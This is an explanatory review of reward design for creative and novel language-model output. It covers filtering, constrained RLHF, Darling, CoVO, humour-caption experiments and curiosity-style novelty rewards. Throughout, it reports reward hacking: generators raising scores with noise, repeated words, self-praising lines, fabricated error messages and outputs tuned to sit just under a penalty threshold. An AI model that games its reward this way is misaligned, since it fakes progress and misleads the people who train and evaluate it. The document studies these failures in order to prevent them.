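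Another approach is to filter finished texts. In the earlier example of best-of-n, 1% of a generator's jokes were broken, 0.1% were inspired, and the scorer preferred the broken ones. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the broken jokes before the scorer picks a winner. If n counts the jokes before filtering, the chance of an inspired winner is

P(inspired) = 0.999ⁿ − 0.998ⁿ

| Broken jokes removed | Peak chance of an inspired joke | n at the peak | Chance at n = 10,000 |
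|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 95 | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 693 | 0.005% |
| 99% | 72% | About 2,400 | 37% |

A decent filter raises the best achievable chance of success about sevenfold and lets the user search much harder before that chance starts to fall. But it still falls eventually unless the filter catches every broken joke.

The table assumes that the filter never rejects an inspired joke, which is optimistic because inspired jokes are unusual too. If the 90% filter also rejected half the inspired jokes, the peak would drop from 25% to about 15%.

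Filters work less well under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, because training makes the failures they miss more common. If a filter catches gibberish but misses jokes with irrelevant wizards, the generator learns to produce more wizard jokes, and a filter that removed 90% of the broken jokes at the start may remove very few by the end. The formula for the best generator leads to the same conclusion. With a perfectly enforced filter and w = b, the generator spreads its output evenly over everything the filter accepts, so the output is only as good as a typical accepted text. Whoever builds the filter therefore has to know in advance what the failures will look like.

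### Holding each score at a useful level

Developers can also train a model to reach a particular score instead of the highest possible one. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use "proxy point" for the score beyond which further increases do harm. They looked for these points by training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations.

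Moskovitz and colleagues used two scores as rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of wording and variety to stand in for true quality. When they trained on either score alone without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results to find the best combination of score levels. This combination differed from the two levels they had found separately, so limits that are safe for each score alone can be wrong when the scores are used together.

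In their best method, the generator stays as close to the reference model as it can while holding each score at its target. Training learns the weight of each score as it goes:

change in weight ∝ target − current score

When a score is too low, its weight grows, and when it is too high, its weight shrinks and can turn negative, so training pushes the score back down. A fixed weight, by contrast, keeps pushing the score in the same direction for as long as training lasts.

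This method and a close variant, which requires each score only to reach its target, did better than ordinary training with a KL penalty. For a fair comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to set the fixed weights, the same number they had used to find the targets. The method also held up better when they trained for three times as long. A third variant, which maximised the scores without letting them exceed their targets, did worse, apparently because training became unstable.

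The targets have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off too early, and setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. Finding them requires some access to the wanted property, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried adjusting the targets within a single run by checking quality periodically. This worked well and saved a lot of computation, but the search may have been unusually easy because there were only two scores and a small range of sensible targets.

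When the score is surprisal under the reference model, the generator that reaches a target average with the least KL divergence again follows the temperature formula, p(y) raised to a power. In the example with three texts, the average starts at 0.36 nats, and a target of 0.95 nats gives the same probabilities as w/b = 0.5, which are 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The target sets the temperature automatically and keeps it from rising further, but it can't improve the mixture of fresh jokes and junk that makes up the average. The next section describes a project that tried a stronger KL penalty and a threshold in actual training runs.

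Wang and colleagues measure the wanted property without retraining the generator, which takes less work. They draw several candidates for each of a few prompts, obtain true ratings for them, and fit a weight for every scorer so that the combination picks good candidates. The weights can be negative, so if surprising answers are worse in the sample, the weight on surprise will tend to show this before any optimisation.

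They also calculate how much it helps to combine several scorers that choose between a right and a wrong answer. Under their assumptions, if one scorer is right 69% of the time, 16 equally good scorers with independent errors would be right 98% of the time. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5, the 16 are right only 75% of the time, and adding more scorers never raises that above 76%. Originality scorers are probably closer to the correlated case, since graders from different companies can overrate the same nonsense joke.

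### When to stop

The simplest protection is to stop training before the text gets worse, but it is hard to know when to stop. One way is to have people rate the output regularly and stop when their ratings decline, which Moskovitz and colleagues describe as simple but expensive. This also works poorly when training uses several scores, because each may stop being useful at a different time.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives an early-stopping rule that needs no ratings during training. The paper represents a generator's behaviour as a point in space, and each reward as the direction in which that reward increases fastest. The angle θ between the directions for the score and the wanted property measures how much the two disagree.

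Training at first heads straight in the direction of the score. Eventually it runs into limits, since for example no probability can go below zero, and has to turn. After each turn, the same distance brings a smaller gain in score. The rule is to stop when

gain in score / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain

Every wanted property whose direction is within an angle θ of the score's keeps rising as long as the direction of travel has turned away from the score by less than 90° − θ. After that, at least one of them would fall, and nobody knows whether it is the one that matters. For an angle of 30°, training should stop when the gain in score per unit of distance drops to half its maximum. For 60°, it should stop sooner, at 87%.

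Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a route through a grid, across 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With early stopping, it never fell, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

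The rule requires an upper limit on the angle θ. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. If each whole text counts as a single action, the cosine of θ is the correlation between surprisal and the wanted property over all possible texts, weighted equally. Nearly all possible texts are noise, with high surprisal and no worth, so this correlation is unlikely to be noticeably positive. The angle is therefore probably about 90° or more, which leaves no useful room to optimise under the rule. Surprisal may still be a helpful score for the texts a model normally writes, but keeping it helpful during optimisation requires ratings or some other way to stay among those texts.

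### Multiplying diversity by quality

The most successful recent experiments reward qualities other than improbability itself. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Darling, which credits a text for differing in meaning from other answers to the same prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements decides whether two answers are equivalent. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that are not equivalent to it. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of those has a diversity of 2/3, and the other two each have a diversity of 1.

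The reward is quality × diversity, with quality scored by a reward model. Suppose an old soup joke has a quality of 6 and a diversity of 0.2, and a junk text has a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 1. Multiplying gives the joke 1.2 and the junk 0.5. Adding them, with diversity scaled from 0 to 10, would give the joke 8 and the junk 10.5. The product works only if quality can't be negative, because a text with negative quality would score higher by being less diverse.

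Diversity of this kind also can't exceed 1, so once a joke differs from all its siblings, making it stranger earns nothing more.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 ordinary user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The win rate is for general instructions, the rating is for creative writing, and the last column shows how many answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

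| Training | Win rate | Creative rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO on quality alone | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DivPO: prefer the most diverse good answer | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| Darling: quality × diversity | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half the variety, and Darling restored that variety while scoring higher on quality. On a model with 70 billion parameters, Darling again beat GRPO trained on quality alone, with a win rate of 80.4% against 73.3%, a creative rating of 1,531 against 1,261, and 4.26 distinct answers against 2.31.

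The extra reward for unlikely answers is the closest of these methods to rewarding surprisal. Compared with plain GRPO, it improved both models' creative rating and variety but reduced their win rates. A moderate reward for improbability, combined with a quality score, therefore helped somewhat, though far less than rewarding diversity of meaning.

Some of Darling's lead in win rate comes from a separate change to GRPO, which normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With that division, four jokes with nearly identical scores produce updates as large as four with very different ones, and when the scores are noisy, this mostly amplifies the noise. Darling omits the division. When Li and colleagues also omitted it from plain GRPO, the smaller model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half the way to Darling's 55.2%. On creative prompts in another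 test, the gap nearly vanished, at 68.1% against 68.8%. The gain in variety does come from Darling's diversity reward, since plain GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

Adding the two scores seems to work almost as well as multiplying them. When Li and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and added them, the win rate was 53.2% and the number of distinct answers was 5.23, both only slightly lower than with multiplication. They prefer multiplication partly because it doesn't require choosing weights.

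How the method measures diversity matters more. In one variant, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. The win rate stayed close to Darling's, at 53.8%, but the number of distinct answers fell to 3.59. On competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 22.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for Darling. The model had learned to raise its diversity score by switching languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was.

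The mathematics results are the strongest evidence for Darling because no learned grader marked them. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.0% of problems with Darling and 53.4% with plain GRPO when allowed 128 attempts at each. The evidence is weaker for jokes and stories because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them, and such graders can rate fluent nonsense too highly.

Darling needs to start with a quality score that holds up under training and a classifier that can tell a new idea from a rewording. Li and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for mathematics, so one built for general prompts may not recognise that two differently worded soup jokes are the same joke.

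## Rewarding surprise together with relevance

Darling depends on a trained quality score, and good ones are hard to get for jokes and stories. An ordinary language model can at least check whether a text is relevant. If a reader can guess the request from the answer, the answer probably fits the request. "They brought me Tuesday" is an odd line, but a reader can tell from the rest of the joke that someone asked about soup, which they couldn't tell from a paragraph on drainage law. The main repair for surprise scores is therefore to reward text that is improbable given the prompt but still lets a model recover the prompt.

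Other researchers also think that surprise should not be rewarded alone. In *VANE*, He, Guo and colleagues call rewards for diversity alone one-sided when training models to reason, because such rewards don't identify logical errors or hallucinations. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* counts a text as novel only to the extent that it is both original and good. By that measure, asking for novelty in the prompt had a fairly small effect, often raising originality but lowering quality.

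### Recovering the prompt from the text

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly a prompt x and a text y point to each other:

PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) = log p(x | y) − log p(x)

The first form measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the text, and the second measures how much the text raises the probability of the prompt. The two are equal by Bayes' theorem. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests asks for a soup joke. If a text makes it 90% likely that this was the request, the PMI is ln 900, or 6.8 nats. If a paragraph on drainage law lowers the probability of that request to 1 in 10,000, the PMI is −2.3 nats.

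PMI alone does nothing for freshness, since the old joke about the fly gives the request away as clearly as a new joke would. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore start from PMI but give its two parts separate weights:

λ₁ log p(y | x) − λ₂ log p(y)

Language models normally compute the probability of a text given some prompt, so p(y) by itself is hard to obtain. Bayes' theorem supplies a replacement:

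log p(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | y)

Substituting this gives

(λ₁ − λ₂) log p(y | x) + λ₂ log p(x | y) − λ₂ log p(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to one prompt, so it can go. Writing λ_v for λ₂ and λ_o for λ₂ − λ₁ leaves the Context-based score for Value and Originality, or CoVO:

CoVO(x, y) = λ_v log p(x | y) − λ_o log p(y | x)

The first term, value, is high when the text makes the prompt easy to guess. The second, originality, is the surprisal of the text given the prompt.

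Franceschelli and Musolesi set both weights to 1 in their experiments, which has an awkward consequence. Equal weights mean that λ₁ is zero, and the formula they started from then contains only −λ₂ log p(y), the surprisal of the text without any prompt. More generally,

CoVO(x, y) = (λ_v − λ_o) × PMI(x, y) − λ_o log p(y) + a constant

so relevance earns something only if λ_v is larger than λ_o. With equal weights, whatever an irrelevant text loses in value it gets back in originality, because the prompt made it less likely.

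The table shows this with invented figures in nats. The request alone has a surprisal of 6.9, as before.

| Text | Surprisal of text given request | Surprisal of request given text | CoVO, λ_v = λ_o = 1 | CoVO, λ_v = 1, λ_o = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fly joke | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| Joke in which soup stands for parliament | 40 | 0.5 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Paragraph on drainage law | 60 | 12 | 48 | 3 |
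| Noise | 240 | 6.9 | 233.1 | 53.1 |
| "Soup joke:" and then the same noise | 246 | 0.1 | 245.9 | 61.4 |

Reducing the weight on originality ranks the parliament joke above the drainage law, so CoVO can discourage a change of subject. It is much less effective against noise. Noise carries no information about the request, so the request is as hard to guess as it would be with no text. The resulting loss is fixed at 6.9 nats, while the gain from surprisal has no limit. A small enough weight on originality would rank plain noise below the parliament joke. No positive weight does this for the last text, because it is both more surprising than the joke and easier to trace to the request. Keeping noise out still requires something else, such as a KL penalty or a probability floor.

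### Three adjustments to the formula

These sums assume that both probabilities come from one consistent distribution. In practice, CoVO makes three changes that break the exact cancellation.

The first is to average each term over its own number of tokens. This changes the effective weight of value to λ_v divided by the length of the prompt, and that of originality to λ_o divided by the length of the text. If λ_v and λ_o are equal, relevance should count in a text's favour when the text is longer than the prompt, as with a 30-token poem written for a two-word prompt. It should count against the text when the text is shorter, as with a one-line caption for a long description.

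The second change is to subtract, at each position, the log-probability of the most likely token:

originality = average over tokens of [ln(probability of the likeliest token) − ln(probability of the actual token)]

After "The soup was too", "hot" now scores 0, "cold" 1.2, "political" 2.5 and the junk token 3.9. The order is the same as for surprisal, but random digits lose their advantage, as they do with oddballness. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the same adjustment to the value term. A prompt can be worded in many ways, so any particular wording is rather improbable even given a perfectly relevant text, and the raw value would be much lower than the raw originality.

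The third change is to how the scorer predicts the prompt. A language model given a poem won't naturally continue with the request for that poem, so Franceschelli and Musolesi add a question. In the poetry experiment, the question asks for the poem's style in two words, and the scorer only has to recover something like "dark haiku".

The two terms come from differently worded queries, so they may not satisfy Bayes' theorem. Relevance may therefore carry more or less weight than the algebra implies, and only experiments can show which.

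### Poems and mathematics

In early experiments, Franceschelli and Musolesi trained Llama 3 8B to write poems in a requested tone and style. One version used CoVO unchanged. Two others standardised value and originality separately, subtracting each term's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that neither could dominate just because it varied more. A fourth used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, here ranked by CoVO. To measure copying, they searched about 84,000 public-domain poems for the longest run of tokens shared with each output.

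| Training | Free of noisy text, training prompts | Free of noisy text, new prompts | Longest copy, training prompts | Longest copy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 57 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Plain CoVO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 | 41 |
| Standardised within each batch | 0.76 | 0.40 | 19 | 6 |
| Standardised with running averages | 0.80 | 0.60 | 7 | 7 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 14 | 40 |

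Standardising within each batch cut the longest copied passage on training prompts from 57 tokens to 19, but a quarter of the poems for those prompts and most of the poems for new prompts contained noise. Each proportion comes from only 25 poems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall from 25 clean poems to 10 on new prompts is too large to dismiss.

The noise included web addresses, and the running-average version also inserted fragments of code. One "dark" haiku from the batch-standardised version was almost entirely noise. It had an originality of 1.69 and a value of −3.40, against 1.08 and −2.60 for the untrained model's haiku. With equal weights, the noisy haiku has a slightly lower total, at −1.70 against −1.52. Standardising gave originality more influence, which was apparently enough for noise to earn a higher reward.

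Plain CoVO had the opposite problem. It kept the poems readable but barely raised originality, and on new prompts the longest copied passage grew from 8 tokens to 41. The model reproduced part of the Song of Solomon when asked for a mysterious hymn, and included passages from the Declaration of Independence in a reflective one. These copies scored very low on originality, so the value term presumably outweighed the originality term.

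The value score can also be exploited easily. One limerick that scored very well on it kept using the word "poem" and included the line "My poem is hard and great." A scorer that has to identify the style of such a text can easily classify it as a poem.

The same researchers also applied CoVO to a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, the model solved 77.96% before training and 78.97% after training with plain CoVO. That is 13 more questions out of 1,319, a difference that chance could easily produce. On MATH, a harder set, its score went from 33.55% to 33.38%. CoVO did no visible harm, but there is no good evidence that it helped.

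Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that training on CoVO may lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without writing anything more valuable or original. They suspect that the web addresses are an example.

### A cartoon caption is a harder test

Later experiments used GRPO and went better. Lange (2026) reports in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* that the poems repeated fewer famous lines and kept better to their metre, and that answers to general prompts became more varied without getting worse. Lange, a master's student at Chalmers University of Technology, wanted to know whether CoVO could also make a model funnier.

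Incongruity-resolution theory offers a good reason to try rewarding surprise together with relevance. According to the theory, a joke first presents something that doesn't fit, then lets the listener find an interpretation in which it does. Originality could stand for the incongruity, and value for the connection that resolves it.

Lange's main task was to write captions for the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, which has public ratings for well over a million captions. He first trained a humour judge on pairs of captions for the same cartoon. On 47 test cartoons, the judge picked the caption that people had rated higher 64.65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rankings of all the captions for a cartoon had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the human rankings.

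The judge was least reliable among the captions people found very funny, where reliability mattered most. In one cartoon, hunters have made camp on a mammoth's back. People preferred "Pachydermatologists", which treats the hunters as a skin complaint, but the judge picked "I prefer it to the spray", a line that would suit almost any cartoon about a doctor.

The generator was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that received a written description of each cartoon. Lange first trained it to imitate about 70,000 captions from the top tenth of the ratings. He then trained it with GRPO on five rewards: the judge alone, CoVO alone, an equal mixture of the two, the value term alone and the originality term alone. The imitation-trained model also scored captions for CoVO, so a caption had to be surprising to a model already trained on the usual jokes.

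### What happened at a cautious learning rate

At Lange's standard settings, GRPO changed almost nothing. The model's average judge score was 0.847 before training and 0.847 or 0.848 in the five trained versions. Between 68% and 75% of captions were identical from one version to another. When he repeated the training with three random seeds, the largest difference between any two rewards was about 0.005.

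Lange tested several possible causes. A dummy reward for captions above a minimum length rose by 26% in 500 steps, so the training code could optimise a simple reward. Removing the KL penalty had no effect. Neither did using larger groups, of up to 32 captions, to make the comparisons less noisy, or ignoring pairs of scores that were too close for the judge to separate reliably.

He also tried a generator that could see the cartoon, which required another way to compute relevance. A text model can't give the probability of a picture, so Lange used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. An ideal matching function for that task is proportional to p(y | x)/p(y), and its logarithm is PMI plus a constant. Therefore

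cos(e(x), e(y)) / τ = PMI(x, y) + C(x)

where e(x) and e(y) are the embeddings of the picture and the caption, τ is a number learned in training, and C(x) is the same for every caption of one picture. If CLIP had learned its task perfectly, ranking captions by cosine would be the same as ranking them by PMI.

During training, this reward fell from 18.6 to 15.7, and the share of distinct captions fell from 76% to 32%. The captions referred to objects in the picture, but Lange found them more descriptive than funny. Plain descriptions are, after all, very easy to trace back to their pictures.

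### What happened at higher learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the generator's weights. Lange raised it in tenfold steps, and the judge's scores finally rose, reaching 1.09 when the judge was the only reward, but the captions were worthless. Each collapsed model wrote the same text for all 44 validation cartoons. One produced "myth myth myth", another only blank space, and another "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle".

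Using CoVO as the reward produced "sorry" 44 times. This may mean one very long caption repeating the word, or a one-word caption for each of the 44 cartoons. The second reading would fit the earlier calculation that averaging surprisal over length favours extremely short texts.

The versions trained on CoVO collapsed at ten times the standard learning rate, while the version trained on the judge alone did not collapse until a hundred times that rate. Lange had hoped that CoVO would restrain the exploitation of the judge, but combining the two at a high learning rate gave the worst judge score, 0.621, well below the model's starting score.

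Lange tried to teach the judge that such captions are bad by adding empty captions, repeated words and clutter to its training data, all with a humour score of zero. The judge learned to recognise the artificial examples in training almost perfectly, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and it still scored the "sorry" output above natural captions. Because the judge failed a check he had set in advance, Lange didn't train a generator on it.

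DPO had a similar result, but it was harder to see. Lange had the model write captions, ranked them by the judge and CoVO together, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The first round improved CoVO but hardly changed the judge's score, and later rounds lost the improvement. The later models' captions looked normal at a temperature of 0.8, the setting used for evaluation. At 1.0 the captions were two and a half times as long, and at 0.7 they were a jumble of tokens from several languages.

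Lange concludes that the problem lies in the rewards, not the optimiser. The collapses support this, since the judge scored "sorry" above a caption. However, the settings tested were tenfold apart, which leaves a wide untested range between a model that barely changes and one that collapses. Lange also says that CoVO's own contribution can't be determined until the reward is harder to exploit, which seems right.

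### What people preferred

Lange then asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which produced 920 rankings. Each set had one caption written by a person, one by the model before GRPO and one by the model trained on the judge and CoVO together. The table shows participants' first choices alongside the automatic scores for each source's captions over the whole test set.

| Source | Ranked first | Judge's score | Originality | Value |
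|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.4% | 0.806 | 3.26 | −2.37 |
| Model before GRPO | 18.9% | 0.847 | 1.70 | −2.37 |
| Model after GRPO | 14.7% | 0.848 | 1.75 | −2.37 |

Participants preferred the earlier model's caption to the trained model's 51.8% of the time, which is no clear preference. They preferred the human caption to the trained model's 78.9% of the time.

The judge ranked the three sources in nearly the opposite order. This is partly because the participants saw human captions from the top tenth of the ratings, whereas the judge scored a broader sample. Even so, it is hard to trust a judge that rates a small model's captions above those of people trying to win a contest.

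The originality term separates people from models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A model usually assigns lower surprise scores to its own output than to anyone else's text, so unfunny human captions would probably score high too. The value term's averages for people and models agree to two decimal places, so recoverability of the description did not detect whatever made the human captions better.

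The study fairly tests the model Lange ended up with, and its 920 rankings make it unlikely that the model is a large improvement. But it is a poor test of the idea behind CoVO, because the two models wrote mostly identical captions. Even when the captions differed, the jokes could be similar. For a cartoon about a rocket car, both captions began with what the GPS had said about the route.

### Incongruity without resolution

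Lange's explanation is that both the judge and CoVO respond to incongruity, whether or not anything resolves it. His clearest examples come from a second task, in which a model changes one word of a news headline to make it funny. In a headline about migration shaping Florida politics, one edit replaced "Florida" with "tree". People rated "tree politics" 0.4 out of 3 for funniness, while a judge trained on headlines rated it 2.94. In another headline, Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings him a Coke. When "Coke" was changed to "comb", people rated the result 2.6 and the judge rated it 0.23.

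"Comb" is less surprising than "tree", since butlers do bring combs. It is funnier because readers know about Trump's hair and can suddenly see why he might have such a button, whereas "tree" remains odd.

The value term was supposed to detect this difference, but it measures whether a model can recover the subject from the text. "Pachydermatologists" might help a model guess that the cartoon contains a mammoth, though the caption "Mammoth, hunters, tent" would help more. Resolution requires a second interpretation that makes sense of the whole scene, and a text can identify its subject precisely without offering one.

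The captions had the same weakness. Lange read 1,400 of them for two cartoons and judged that about half engaged with the scene only superficially and another quarter ignored it. For a cartoon in which a caveman paints a mammoth, the model repeatedly used "the elephant in the room", which relates to the mammoth but not to the painting.

Training on CoVO also made the headline edits less varied. Originality rose from 9.57 to 10.22, while the number of distinct replacement words fell from 22.6 to 20.8 per 100 edits. "Hair" appeared 126 times instead of 82. Every version of the model changed "attack" to "toupee" in a headline about a foiled terrorist plot. CoVO scores each text separately, as most graders do, so it can't penalise repetition across texts.

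Lange's diagnosis is plausible, but he based it on selective evidence. The headline examples come from the 25 cases with the largest errors, and the headline judge was barely better than guessing on unfamiliar headlines, at 56.8%. He also coded the cartoon captions by himself. The participants' comments offer some independent support, since several complained that captions only described the drawing or missed the detail that made it absurd.

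### Relevance as the only reward

*Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, an unreviewed blog post, describes small experiments that rewarded relevance without also rewarding surprise. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to summarise records of software agents fixing code, using rewards from a frozen model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the summaries' faithfulness from 1 to 5. Before this training, the model's summaries averaged 2.1.

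The first reward was log p(summary | original), which is high when the summary is likely text to follow the original. As a detector, it had picked the better of two summaries in 44 of 48 cases, but when the model was trained to maximise it, the summaries collapsed by step 30. The model first produced plausible but made-up error messages, then repeated the name of a piece of code, then wrote strings of digits. By step 190 it produced only dashes and quotation marks, which received one of the best rewards of the run. Each kind of text was easier to predict than the last and depended less on the original.

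Making the KL penalty five times stronger kept the text readable for longer, but its best faithfulness score was still only 2. Another attempt scored the summary in both directions, by also computing log p(original | summary), and used the lower score in the hope that no text could exploit both. Faithfulness fell to 1 even sooner, by step 20, as the model found fragments such as "serial" that were fairly probable in both directions.

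A threshold penalty worked better for a while. The experimenter gave a fixed penalty of −10 to any summary whose probability without the original exceeded a threshold, since such text is likely to be generic. At step 30, one summary scored 4 for faithfulness and named the right file and fix. By step 50 the score had fallen to 1, because the model had learned to keep its generic text just under the threshold.

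PMI replaces the threshold with a continuous penalty:

reward = log p(summary | original) − log p(summary)

A string of dashes is about equally probable with and without the original, so it now gets almost no reward. Researchers had already used this comparison as a training reward for chatbots in 2016. The experimenter here ran the new reward with four random seeds.

| Step | Mean faithfulness | Mean reward |
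|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

None of the four runs collapsed into gibberish or repetition, which is an improvement. But between steps 10 and 70, the reward rose from 0.67 to 1.67 while faithfulness halved, falling below the model's starting level. The summaries drifted into commentary about themselves and broken formatting. The post says that PMI never collapsed to the lowest mark, but its figures for steps 40 and 70 range from 1 to 2, so at least one run had reached the lowest mark by then.

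The last reward was log p(original | summary), which corresponds to CoVO's value term. Its single run was erratic, with faithfulness rising to 4 at step 30 and dropping to 1 at step 60. The reward was lowest when the summaries were worst, so the experimenter thinks it at least remained a reliable signal of quality. This holds only in part, because the reward was not highest for the most faithful summary. That summary, marked 4, had a reward of −1.05, while three summaries marked 2 had slightly higher rewards, from −1.02 to −0.85.

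In theory, the last two rewards should have trained the model the same way. Both equal PMI, apart from log p(original), which is the same for every summary of one original and so cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. For the same reason, the experimenter's suggestion of subtracting log p(original) in future runs would change nothing. The two rewards may have behaved differently because a language model's estimates in the two directions don't match, because the score averages over tokens, or by chance.

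These experiments are very small. Every reward except PMI had one run, each update used a single record and four summaries of it, and no person graded the results. The post's explanation for the difference between the two directions is still worth testing. If the reward is the probability of the summary, the model chooses the tokens being scored, so it can raise the reward by writing more predictable ones. If the reward is the probability of the original, the summary has to help predict up to 2,048 tokens that the model cannot change. A two-word description of a poem is also fixed, but it is so short that repeating the word "poem" helps predict it.

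## Scores that change as text is generated

Lange's headline model kept writing "hair" because CoVO's scorer was frozen and scored the hundredth use as highly as the first. If the scorer also learns from the generator's output, a repeated trick stops scoring highly. Noise is harder to eliminate this way because each new random string differs from earlier ones.

### Novelty search with an archive

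Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search stores earlier outputs in an archive. It scores each new output by its average distance from the k most similar ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, a₁) + … + d(x, a_k)]

Here a₁ to a_k are the nearest texts in the archive, and d is a distance, for instance between embeddings. A fixed embedding-distance score always compares every soup joke with the same texts. With an archive and k = 1, the first joke about a wizard might score 0.6, its distance from its nearest neighbour. Once that joke is in the archive, a second wizard joke might be only 0.1 from it and so score 0.1.

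As Gwern explains in *Novelty Nets* (2024), novelty search ignores the final goal for a while and builds up a library of varied results, which someone then ranks by what they wanted. This suits creative work, where people often can't say what they want until they see it. A simpler version draws many samples at a high temperature and keeps the most dissimilar ones, and another deletes any sample too close to a stored one. Neither changes the generator, so they can't do much if it nearly always writes the same kind of thing. A hundred samples may be hardly more varied than ten and take ten times as long to review.

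Once the archive is full of wizard jokes, another wizard joke scores low, but there is always another absurd combination to try. A list of 1,000 nouns allows about 166 million different sets of three, so a search could keep replacing one set, such as soup, moon and lawsuit, with another for longer than anyone will run it. Whether gibberish also keeps scoring as new depends on how distance is measured. An embedding model might place most gibberish in one small region, which would soon fill up, whereas a measure that compares exact wording would count every random string as new.

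### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Curiosity rewards replace the archive with a neural network. Researchers developed them for software agents that explore mazes and video games, where ordinary rewards can be very rare. At each step, the network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the error:

curiosity = (distance between predicted and actual next state)²

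The network then trains on what happened, so a situation the agent has met many times becomes easy to predict and yields almost no reward.

Random network distillation (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) measures novelty without predicting the future. One network has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits. Its error is the novelty score, which is small on states like the ones it has trained on and usually large on unfamiliar ones. If the states were jokes, the second network would match the first on wizard jokes after enough examples, and the agent would stop getting a reward for them.

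Suppose an agent in a maze comes across a television showing static. No network can predict the next frame, so its prediction error stays high and the agent may keep watching indefinitely. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues demonstrated this "noisy TV problem" in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2019) with curiosity-driven agents in a simulated maze. When the researchers added a TV and an action that changed the channel at random, the agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some got there in longer runs.

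Random network distillation solves part of this problem, because the second network learns to reproduce numbers that depend only on the current picture and involve no chance. If the TV has 30 channels, the second network can learn all 30. But static hardly ever repeats a frame, so each frame may still count as unfamiliar. A language model trained on such a reward can generate similarly unfamiliar input itself by writing random strings.

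### Rewarding progress instead of error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a curious system should be rewarded for improving its predictions. Noise then yields reward only until the predictor has learned all it can about it.

Suppose the scorer sees a batch of random 20-digit strings and a batch of wizard jokes in every round. It can learn only that the strings consist of digits, so its error on them can't stay below 20 × ln 10, or about 46 nats. The other figures are invented. Each error is the scorer's average on new texts before it trains on them.

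| Round | Error, random digits | Progress, random digits | Error, wizard jokes | Progress, wizard jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | – | 50 | – |
| 2 | 47 | 13 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 46 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 46 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

When the generator is rewarded for error, the digits score higher than the jokes in every round, and three times as high by the fifth. When it is rewarded for progress, the score for the digits drops to zero and the score for the jokes soon gets close to zero, so the generator has to try something else.

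The table uses new texts in each round so that memorising a string doesn't count as progress. If the scorer's error were measured on the same string before and after training on it, the scorer could memorise the digits and record up to 46 nats of progress. The same could happen with each new string, so noise would continue to score as highly as before. Using new texts avoids this, but someone has to decide which texts count as the same kind.

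### Novelty nets

Gwern proposes a small network that learns, while people are using a generator, to recognise everything the generator has already produced. He describes it mainly for images but says that it would apply to language models too. It would work like this:

1. The novelty net reads the embedding of an unfinished output and estimates the probability that the generator has produced it before.
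2. The software adjusts the unfinished output slightly to lower that probability, while the generator's usual objectives keep up the quality.
3. The finished output becomes a training example for the novelty net, labelled as already seen.
4. The next output then has to differ from this one too.

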